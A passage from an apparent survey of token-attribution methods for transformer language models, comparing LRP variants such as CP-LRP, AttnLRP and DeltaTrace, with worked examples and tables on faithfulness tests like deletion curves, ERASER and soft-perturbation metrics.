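The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and their weights are 3 and −1, so they contribute 6 and −1 to an output of 5. If the output has a relevance of 10, the inputs get 12 and −2. If the layer also adds a bias of 5, the output is 10, the inputs get 6 and −1, and the bias gets the other 5. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, count the bias as one more input, which preserves the total relevance, although no token receives the bias's share. One can also divide that share equally among the inputs.

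When a nonlinear function acts on one number at a time, LRP gives that number all the relevance because it is the only input. For the earlier example $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, LRP credits $x$ with the full output of 1, whereas the gradient is 0. LRP can therefore pass credit through the MLPs, which GlobEnc and ALTI leave out.

### Holding normalization fixed

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input is itself a form of LRP, with a rule for each layer that follows from the chain rule. This let them find the layers where the total changes. At a normalization step with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$,

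$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

Because $\epsilon$ is tiny, the bracket is almost zero and nearly all of the total is lost. This happens because normalization removes a vector's size. Doubling every entry leaves the output the same, so the slope in that direction is zero, and gradient times input uses that slope to estimate the effect of shrinking the vector.

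Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. Normalization then becomes a linear layer, and the rule above applies. In software, this takes one instruction that stops the gradient from flowing through the divisor. On film reviews, the scores added up to the model's output, apart from small losses that Ali and colleagues attributed to biases.

The test of the scores starts from a text of "unknown" tokens and puts the real words back, most relevant first. A faithful ranking quickly restores the probability of the correct class, which gives a larger area under the curve of that probability. On SST-2, the area was 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.907 with the normalization divisor held fixed. Holding the attention weights fixed as well raised it only to 0.908. On IMDB, fixing the attention weights alone lowered it from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the improvement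 on these reviews therefore came from the rule for normalization and is weak evidence about how to treat attention.

When a word makes a vector longer, normalization shrinks the effect of everything else in the vector. Because the rule treats the divisor as fixed, it leaves this reduction out of the word's score.

### All to the values, or half to the weights

Holding the attention weights fixed also makes attention a linear layer, with the values as its inputs. The values then get all the relevance, and the queries and keys get none. Later papers call the combination of the two fixed quantities CP-LRP. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) call CP-LRP's rule for products "signal-take-all" and trace it to earlier work on recurrent networks.

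Gradient times input needs a replacement here because it counts a product twice. For 2 × 3, it gives each factor a credit of 6, or 12 in total. Ali and colleagues find that the error in an attention head depends on how the query–key scores vary together with the values.

AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the weights and half to the values. If a head's output is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, then, leaving out the stabilizer,

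$$R_{a_i} = R_{v_i} = \frac{a_i v_i}{2\,o}\,R_o .$$

For a single product, this is also the Shapley value if an absent factor counts as zero, as in the earlier case where both words are needed.

The half that goes to the weights must then pass through the softmax to the query–key scores $z_i$. AttnLRP uses gradient times input for this step:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Bigl(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Bigr).$$

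Each score's relevance is finally split equally between the query and the key.

Suppose a head's query–key scores for two tokens are 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are 4 and 0, so the head's output is 3. The weights get 1.5 of the credit, all of it for the first token. The softmax rule then gives the first score 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.41, and the second score nothing, so the other 1.09 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros gives every token a weight of $1/N$. They regard this default as a kind of bias, which absorbs relevance as other biases do.

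A more troubling problem is that the rule can assign different credit to the same computation. Adding 5 to both query–key scores doesn't change the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the rule now gives the two scores credits of about 2.29 and −1.88, so the second token appears to oppose the output.

In the original experiments, on models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP and various methods based on gradients or attention. It also needs only one backward pass.

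### Dividing a measured difference

CP-LRP and AttnLRP both use a single run of the model. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, compares two runs with the same response. One uses the real prompt, and the other replaces every token under study with an end-of-text token. The target score is the log-probability of the response. DeltaTrace measures how much this score differs between the runs and divides the difference among the tokens under study.

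Let $A$ be the attention weights, $V$ the values and $Y = AV$ the output, with subscript 1 for the real run, 0 for the reference run and $\Delta$ for the difference. Substituting $A_1 = A_0 + \Delta A$ and $V_1 = V_0 + \Delta V$ into $A_1V_1 - A_0V_0$ gives

$$\Delta Y = A_0\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,V_0 + \Delta A\,\Delta V .$$

The last term exists only because both factors changed. DeltaTrace gives half of it to each:

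$$\Delta Y = \bigl(A_0 + \tfrac12\Delta A\bigr)\Delta V + \Delta A\,\bigl(V_0 + \tfrac12\Delta V\bigr) = \bar A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,\bar V .$$

Bars denote averages over the two runs. The change in the values is therefore multiplied by the mean weights, and the change in the weights is multiplied by the mean values.

Suppose the weights move from (0.5, 0.5) in the reference run to (0.75, 0.25) in the real one, and the values from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The output rises from 0 to 3. The mean weight on the first token is 0.625 and its mean value is 2, so the values get a credit of 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 and the weights get 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The second token contributes nothing because its value is zero in both runs.

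| Method | Credit through the values | Credit through the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DeltaTrace | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 3, so we can't use conservation to choose between the methods. The DeltaTrace figures are averages over the two possible orders of the changes. If the values change first, the output rises by 2, and the weights then add 1. If the weights change first, the output stays the same, and the values then add 3.

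If the weights were the same in both runs, AttnLRP would still give them half the credit, while DeltaTrace, like CP-LRP, would give them none. If the values were (4, 0) in both runs and only the weights changed, the output would rise from 2 to 3, and DeltaTrace would credit the whole increase to the weights. Masking only "the author of the play" might change the weights in this way, since the names stay in place while the model's attention shifts between them.

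DeltaTrace applies the same idea to the rest of the model. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies slopes at one point, whereas DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs. For $\min(x,1)$, this credits $x$ with the full change of 1, as integrated gradients does. Under each rule, the change in a step's output is an exact weighted sum of the changes in its inputs, so passing the output's credit back to the inputs preserves the total. Repeating this back to the embeddings gives token scores that add up to the difference between the runs. For normalization, the rule uses the divisors from both runs, so a word can get credit for changing a vector's length.

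The softmax needs more care because tokens compete for attention. If $m_i$ is the slope that arrives at the weight of token $i$, the slope at its query–key score is

$$\ell_i\,(m_i - \bar m), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{a_{1,i} - a_{0,i}}{\ln a_{1,i} - \ln a_{0,i}}, \qquad \bar m = \frac{\sum_k \ell_k m_k}{\sum_k \ell_k}.$$

In the example, the slopes at the weights are the mean values, 2 and 0, and the formula turns them into about 0.455 and −0.455. The second result is negative because a higher score for the second token would draw attention away from the first, which has the larger value. If the scores start at (0, 0) and end at (1.10, 0), the first score gets 1.10 × 0.455, or 0.5, of credit. This is all the credit that came through the weights, so none is lost to a bias. Adding 5 to both scores in both runs wouldn't change the result.

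### The same function with different credit

The result can also depend on the order in which the software multiplies. You et al. use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, with the credit for each multiplication split equally between its two factors. If the software computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12, and the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

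| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, either way | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out and integrated gradients depend only on the function a model computes, a property called implementation invariance. DeltaTrace lacks this property, since its rule for products gives the same two answers as equal splitting when all three factors are zero in the reference run.

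You et al. also tested this in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. Its attention had no softmax, so it could multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The two orders gave two versions of the network with the same parameters, both computing the same function. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. Scores can therefore be independent of the implementation and still disagree with the effects of removal. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications rules out this reordering, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the problem is there.

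Even for addition, there is more than one way to divide relevance. In *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), LRP works with 47 basic operations, such as adding and multiplying, instead of whole layers, so it can run on many kinds of model without special code for each. For a sum, the paper suggests dividing relevance in proportion to absolute size. If 5 and −2 add up to 3, dividing that 3 this way gives about 2.14 and 0.86, while the usual linear rule gives 5 and −2. Both pairs add up to 3, but the first makes −2 look as if it raised the sum. A transformer adds to the residual stream in every block, so this choice could change a heatmap considerably.

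### Comparing the rules with leave-one-out

You et al. compared the methods on BERT models that classify film reviews. For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time from the model's attention and measured the change in the predicted class's logit. They correlated these changes with each method's scores for every text, then averaged the correlations. They also ran two deletion tests, one removing the highest-scoring tokens first and the other the lowest-scoring. A faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second, so a larger gap between the two results is better.

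| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short SST texts, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. The difference almost disappears on the longer IMDB reviews, which You and colleagues suggest may be because longer texts contain more related words. In the deletion tests, AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap on SST, because removing its highest-scoring tokens first brought the result down to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP has the larger gap on IMDB.

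Leave-one-out has a smaller deletion gap than either form of LRP, and on IMDB its gap is about half as large. This would make sense if reviewers repeat their verdicts, since leave-one-out gives redundant words low scores. A method that correlates highly with leave-one-out may therefore still do poorly when a test removes many tokens. In the two IMDB columns, the deletion tests also removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the correlations are for single tokens.

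You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. Their evidence comes from holding the weights fixed in only some of BERT's twelve layers and using AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, doing so in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve, while the first six gave only 0.29. On IMDB, by contrast, the first seven layers gave 0.30, and the last two lowered the correlation to 0.20. Holding the weights fixed removes both the softmax rule and the equal split that comes before it, so the experiment shows that AttnLRP's treatment of the weights hurts agreement with leave-one-out on SST, but not which of the two rules is responsible.

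### DeltaTrace on a current model

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. The deletion test replaced the highest-scoring tokens with end-of-text tokens in 20 steps while keeping the response fixed. The score is the area under the curve of the response's log-probability, rescaled so that the full prompt gives 1 and the fully masked prompt gives 0, and lower scores are better. In the rows below, the strongest competitor was FlashTrace, a method designed for responses with long written reasoning.

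| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys among distractors | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Follow a variable through 6 assignments | 0.338 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Combine several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

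DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of the 13 tasks, but not on the three that require several keys. With eight keys, even AttnLRP did better. On a second measure, which also compares the fall in log-probability with the share of credit still in the prompt, DeltaTrace was best on all tasks except those with four and eight keys.

The tasks with several keys are awkward to interpret because DeltaTrace did find more of the relevant text in them. With the top 10% of tokens selected, DeltaTrace recovered 13.6% of the evidence for eight keys, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace. It recovered the most evidence in every task that involved finding keys or values or following a variable. On HotpotQA, it found all the supporting facts for 85.4% of the questions, compared with 87.5% for AttnLRP, a difference of one question out of 48.

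The deletion test suits DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its reference, and measures the log-probability of the same response. DeltaTrace therefore divides exactly the difference between the start and end of the deletion curve, while AttnLRP divides an output without comparing it with a masked prompt. DeltaTrace's lead over AttnLRP may come as much from its choice of reference and target as from its rule for weights and values. A fairer test of that rule would keep DeltaTrace's two runs and change only how it splits the product of weights and values.

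The method takes little enough time and memory for ordinary use. It requires two forward runs and one backward pass, and the extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. It took 11.4 seconds to process 16 examples, about the same as the one-step version of FlashTrace. It also works on Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some of its attention with a recurrent memory updated token by token. On that model, it beat FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks in the deletion test.

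### Credit for a word's position

In GPT-2, the input for "dog" is the sum of an embedding and a position vector, so its relevance belongs partly to the word and partly to the word's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) splits this relevance with the linear rule. If an entry is 3 from the embedding plus 1 from the position, and its relevance is 8, the word gets 6 and the position gets 2. A method that counts only the word's 6 loses the other 2, so relevance is not conserved.

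Many newer models have no position vector to credit because they use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The query–key score then reflects how far apart two words are. In these models, position affects the output only through the attention weights. CP-LRP gives those weights no relevance, so it can't credit position.

Bakish and colleagues' method, PA-LRP, therefore builds on AttnLRP. It represents each input as a token and one position for each layer. In each layer, the rotation at a position gets half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. A token's final score is the positive relevance of the word plus the positive relevance of its position in every layer. Bakish and colleagues prove that the rules for passing relevance back conserve the total, but the method discards the negative parts at the end, so the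 displayed scores may not add up to the output.

They tested LLaMA 2 7B on film reviews by restoring tokens in order of relevance. The area under the curve was 0.779 for AttnLRP, 0.771 for position alone and 0.796 for both together. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3 8B, position alone did slightly better than AttnLRP (0.374 against 0.365), and the combination scored 0.377.

Scores for position alone work surprisingly well. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries a large part of the signal. But with rotary encoding, the credit for a position comes from the queries and keys at that position, so it may largely show which words the model attended to. The tests can't separate these two explanations, because they hide or restore whole words and never move a word to a different place. Swapping "dog" and another noun in the prompt would be a more direct test of whether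 their order mattered.

### Carrying the shares forward

LRP works backwards from one target, so each new target needs another backward pass. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forwards. It writes the vector at every position as a sum of components, one for each token of the prompt. At the start, the vector at "dog" belongs entirely to "dog". The method then sends all the components through the model together, using the attention weights and normalization divisors from the ordinary run. After every layer, the components at a position still add up exactly to the model's vector there.

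Attention and normalization are easy to apply to the components because both are linear once the weights and divisors are fixed. The MLPs need another rule. For each unit in an MLP, DePass measures how strongly each component pushes it, then uses a softmax of these numbers to divide the unit's output among the components. If three components push by 2, 0 and −1, they get about 84%, 11% and 4%. LRP would give them 200%, 0% and −100%. DePass avoids such large opposing shares, but it gives positive shares to a component that did nothing and to one that pushed the other way. Taken literally, the formula also gives "from" a share of the MLP's output at "dog", although "from" comes later in the prompt and can't affect the output there.

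DePass needs only one decomposed run to provide the components for every position, layer and possible next word. It can also explain a quantity inside the model. Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect untruthful content in a model's inner vectors, then used DePass to find which words of a misleading prompt triggered the classifier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 60.6% of factual statements correctly without misinformation in the prompt and 3.3% with it. Masking the words that DePass identified raised accuracy on the misleading prompts to 59.2%, compared with 16.0% for an earlier method that applies the classifier to each position directly. However, the earlier method did better with two Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

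For ordinary next-word predictions with Llama-2-13b, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by integrated gradients, gradient times input or attention rollout. When the test kept only the top tokens instead, the methods did about equally well. Hong and colleagues didn't include any form of LRP in this comparison.

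Like CP-LRP, DePass gives a word no credit for changing attention weights. In the Shakespeare example, it can show how much of the answer's logit came through the content of each name, but it could miss most of the influence of "the author of the play". Leave-one-out on the whole phrase would be a simple check, since it measures the phrase's effect on the answer through both the values and the weights.

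## Do the tests of faithfulness agree with each other?

Leave-one-out is a useful check on other attribution methods, but it is an attribution method itself, and it doesn't always score well on the standard tests of faithfulness. Most of these tests remove several tokens at once, in an order set by their attribution scores, and measure how the output changes. Researchers rely on them because nobody knows the true attribution for an ordinary prompt. But two tests can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders.

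### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

The most widely used pair of tests comes from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the model's original answer to the prompt $x$, and let $R$ be the tokens with the highest scores, for example the top 20%. The prompt without these tokens is $x^{\setminus R}$, and the prompt with nothing else is $x^R$. Then

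$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

If the model's answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full prompt, 0.3 without the top tokens and 0.8 with only the top tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the answer depended on the top tokens, and low sufficiency is good because it means those tokens were nearly enough for the answer. Sufficiency is negative if the answer becomes more probable without the other tokens.

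Researchers still use both tests on large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to the top 10% to 50% of tokens. It uses these tests because they take little compute and because Chan and colleagues, who compared them with four other measures, found that they favoured more faithful explanations.

A deletion curve doesn't need a fixed cut-off. It removes the tokens step by step and records the output each time. With $S_k$ for the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, the average fall over $L$ steps is

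$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr].$$

A faithful ranking should give a large average fall if the test removes the highest-scoring tokens first, and a small one if it removes the lowest-scoring tokens first. An insertion curve instead starts with an empty prompt and adds the tokens back, beginning with the highest-scoring.

Even for a single method, these tests can give different results. On Nguyen's factual questions, the attribution ranking beat random orders for 91% of the targets under deletion, but for 78% under insertion. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing tokens with zero vectors and measuring the probability of the correct next token. The results below are for film reviews (IMDb), in per cent, summarized over different numbers of tokens. The paper's own method,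 LTP, passes the target token's unembedding vector backwards through the model.

| Method | Top tokens removed (lower is better) | Only top tokens kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Attention rollout | 85.3 | 92.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| DePass | 85.5 | 69.7 |
| LTP | 69.3 | 99.5 |

Attention rollout did slightly worse than random scores when its top tokens were removed, but ranked second among all nine methods when only those tokens were kept. DePass did worse than random scores on both tests, although it did better than random scores on both tests in the study's two other tasks.

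### Removing one word and removing several

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example of how such disagreements can arise. An input has four parts, which we can think of as the words A, B, C and D, and the model's score for the full input is 20. Removing A lowers the score by 12, removing B lowers it by 3, removing C by 2 and removing D by 1. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the words A, B, C, D.

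Removing C and D together, however, lowers the score by 19, because when only one is removed, the other makes up for it. Removing A and B lowers it by only 14. The score is 1 if only A and B stay, 7 if only B and C stay, and 6 if only C and D stay. Any single word alone gives 0. The table compares three rankings, and its last two columns show the average score along a full deletion curve, calculated from these numbers.

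| Ranking | Fall without the top two (higher is better) | Fall with only the top two (lower is better) | Average score, highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | Average score, lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (leave-one-out) | 14 | 19 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| B, C, A, D | 15 | 13 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| C, D, A, B | 19 | 14 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Each of the three rankings is best on at least one test. Comprehensiveness (first column) and the deletion curve (third column) remove words in the same order, but they disagree because the curve also includes the step where only one word is missing, and A makes the biggest difference at that step.

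Leave-one-out scores give the exact effect of removing any one word, but they don't predict the effect of removing a pair. This helps explain why leave-one-out scored below AttnLRP overall on the deletion curves of You and colleagues. On SST, it was the best method when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first (1.11, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP), but not when the highest-scoring tokens were removed first.

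Shanklin and colleagues argue that a set of highlights is ambiguous. It could mean that the answer depends on the highlighted words, that these words are enough to produce the answer, or that each word's score predicts the size of a change in the output. Each test checks a different one of these claims, so they think the choice of test should depend on how people will use the explanation. For example, someone shortening a prompt needs to know whether the highlighted words are enough to keep the answer the same, while someone trying to stop a harmful answer needs to know whether removing those words would change it.

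### When a test and a method share a definition

Some methods have an advantage because the test repeats the operation that defines their scores. The clearest case is conservation, which tests whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Methods designed to conserve the total pass trivially, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Passing is little evidence that a method ranks the tokens well. In Nguyen's experiment, the error in the total was only weakly correlated with how far the ranking beat random orders (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

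Another measure, explanation infidelity, compares the change that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs. If the test removes one token at a time, the measure is the average of

$$\bigl(\phi_i - [s(x) - s(x^{\setminus i})]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$. The bracket is the leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out with the same removal operator always gets a perfect result of 0. In the four-word example, the scores behind the other two rankings get 25.5 and 28.

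The removal operator can give a method a smaller advantage of the same kind. A method that computed its scores with masks is more likely to do well when the test also uses masks. DeltaTrace and its deletion test, for example, both used end-of-text tokens. This is fair if the user wants to know what happens when a mask replaces the word, but a high result is then weak evidence that the method would do well with another operator.

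### The same highlights with two removal operators

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how much the operator matters. It tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The four English tasks were classifying the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST-2) and of full reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and identifying the topic of news articles (AG News). Each task used 500 examples and two attribution methods, gradients and attention weights averaged over all heads and layers.

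The test keeps the top 20% of tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x^R) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty input. In their example, a model calls "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with nothing. The two words therefore preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction.

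To find out whether 79% is good, they repeat the measurement with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats, so if the two words beat 46 of the 50, it is 92%. A random attribution would have a win rate of about 50%, or slightly less because ties count as losses. The test always keeps the top tokens and removes the rest, so it measures a form of sufficiency and not comprehensiveness.

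One operator deletes the other tokens. The second, called retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the label. These are some of the win rates for attention, in per cent:

| Task and model | Deletion | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 74.0 |
| e-SNLI, Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3 | 77.5 |
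| IMDB, Llama 3.2 3B | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| IMDB, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| IMDB, DeepSeek 7B | 84.6 | 80.5 |

In the first row, changing the operator takes the same highlights from very good to worse than random, a gap of 44 percentage points. It also changes which method looks better. Gradients had a win rate of about 84% with either operator, slightly below attention's rate with deletion and about twice attention's rate with replacement text.

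A gap this large is unusual. Across the 21 pairings of a model with a short-text task, the median difference for attention was 1.7 points in favour of deletion, and the second-largest gap was 11.2 points. On the long IMDB reviews, replacement text gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, including the two Llama models, where the gap was more than 20 points. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while replacement text preserves its length.

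The comparison with random sets, which they describe as a way to cancel out the effects of unnatural input, can cancel only the damage that is the same whichever words are kept. If it removed all the damage, the two operators would probably agree more closely. Replacement text can also introduce a new opinion, even after filtering. They therefore recommend reporting both operators, and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence than a high result with one.

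The random sets also show when an attribution does worse than chance. With deletion, this happened in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, 14 of them with gradients and 4 with attention. In four SST-2 sentences examined more closely, the gradients for Llama 3.1 picked out an uninformative word, usually "a", and did worse than every random set with both operators. Most of the 18 results were much closer to chance, though. Nine were within five points of 50%, and only two were below 40%.

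One of the lowest win rates in the study was 15.8%, for attention in GPT-2 on French reviews with deletion. This result may not be stable. In a test that varied the share of tokens kept for GPT-2 and another model, every French win rate at the same 20% setting was at least 49%.

The results also depend on other details of the set-up. For GPT-2 on German text, gradients beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when the test kept 10% of the tokens, but attention won by 66.6% to 42.0% when it kept half. On e-SNLI, changing the wording of the prompt moved the win rate for gradients in GPT-2 from 14.7% to 68.6%. Using GPT-2's unknown-word token as a mask on SST-2 cut the win rate for attention from 59.8% to 12.9%. Masking gave degenerate outputs, and if many of them were identical, counting ties as losses would explain part of that drop.

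### Scores that depend on how many words stay

Soft-perturbation tests avoid a cut-off in a different way. Zhao and Shan designed two of them, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Both need scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which they use as probabilities. In Soft-NS, each token keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. In Soft-NC, each token gets zeros with probability $s_i$. The tests then measure how far the distribution over next tokens has moved, using the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

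$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

$H_0$ is the distance when all the embeddings are zero. Higher is better on both tests.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this design is flawed because larger scores can improve a method's results on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. In Soft-NS, a method whose scores average 0.4 keeps 40% of the words, while one whose scores average 0.1 keeps only 10%. The extra words help preserve the output, whether or not the method ranked them well. In Soft-NC, the first method removes more words, which tends to change the output more.

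On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Of the eight methods tested, only Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM beat random scores, getting 0.138 and keeping 62 words. The same flaw may explain part of HETA's large lead on Soft-NC, since HETA was barely ahead on a conventional deletion test.

Their corrected tests, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, first raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average matches a target $\pi$:

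$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

Suppose one method's scores are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, averaging 0.4, and a second method's scores are 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, averaging 0.22. Taking the square root of the second set ($\alpha = ½$) gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which also average 0.4. Both methods now keep the same number of words on average, and the words' ranking by score hasn't changed. The full test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

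With this correction, random scores had the lowest average on π-Soft-NS for both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but they still beat at least two real methods on π-Soft-NC for each model. Grad-ELLM had the best average on π-Soft-NC for both, but for one model this depended on a single dataset, BoolQ, where results went well above 1. Its average over the other four datasets is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of attention and Value Zeroing.

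Comparing equal numbers of words is fairer, but the model still receives zero vectors, which it never saw in training. Huang and Chan also offer two versions of the test, which either let the model recompute its attention for the altered prompt or hold the attention weights fixed. With fixed weights, a phrase such as "the author of the play" can't affect the output by directing attention to a name, so this version should favour methods that credit only the values.

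### Preparing a model for missing words

Comparing a method's scores with random scores requires no training, and it exposes tests that can't distinguish the method from chance. The main drawback is the extra computation, since 50 random sets require about 50 times as many runs. The altered text is also still unlike the text the model was trained on, so several researchers have trained models to handle missing words.

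The first well-known attempt, ROAR, removes the highest-scoring features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model does badly, the features were important. ROAR needs a separate training run for every attribution method, and the positions of the removed features can reveal the label. For example, if a method always highlights the first word of positive reviews, the new model can learn that a missing first word means "positive".

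Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this leak by removing random parts of the input in training, without looking at any attribution. They fine-tune the model once on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their tokens missing, and never remove more than that in the test. If an attribution marks $s$ of the $n$ tokens as important, the test removes a random share of the marked tokens,

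$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ is the share it would remove without the limit. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the attribution marks 40, and $\beta$ is 10%. Removing half of the marked tokens would mean removing 20, so the limit reduces the share to a quarter, or 10 tokens. The test measures how much accuracy falls, and a second test does the same with the unmarked tokens.

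F-Fidelity was checked by adding more and more random noise to good attributions. A sound test should rank the noisier versions lower. F-Fidelity recovered the correct order better than earlier tests on images, time series and text, whereas the ordinary removal test sometimes rated random attributions above correct ones. This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect noise, but not that it can choose between two reasonable methods. Its limit on removal may also hide the importance of redundant words, because some of them will usually stay in the text. Like ROAR, F-Fidelity tests a substitute for the model that people actually use.

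In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) propose testing and deploying the same specially trained model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of each batch intact and the other half masked at rates from 0 to 100%. Accuracy on unmasked text did not suffer across 16 datasets, though training took about twice as many passes through the data. After this training, a statistical check of the model's inner vectors consistently found no sign that masked text was unfamiliar to the model. Masked text often failed the same check when the model had not been trained this way.

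Their test masks the highest-scoring tokens step by step and recomputes the scores after each step, so a word's score can rise once its duplicate is masked. The results below are the area between the random-masking curve and each method's curve, in per cent. A positive number means the method beat random masking. bAbI-2 is an artificial reading task.

| Method | SST-2, with signs | SST-2, sizes only | bAbI-2, with signs | bAbI-2, sizes only |
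|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | – | 41.1 | – |

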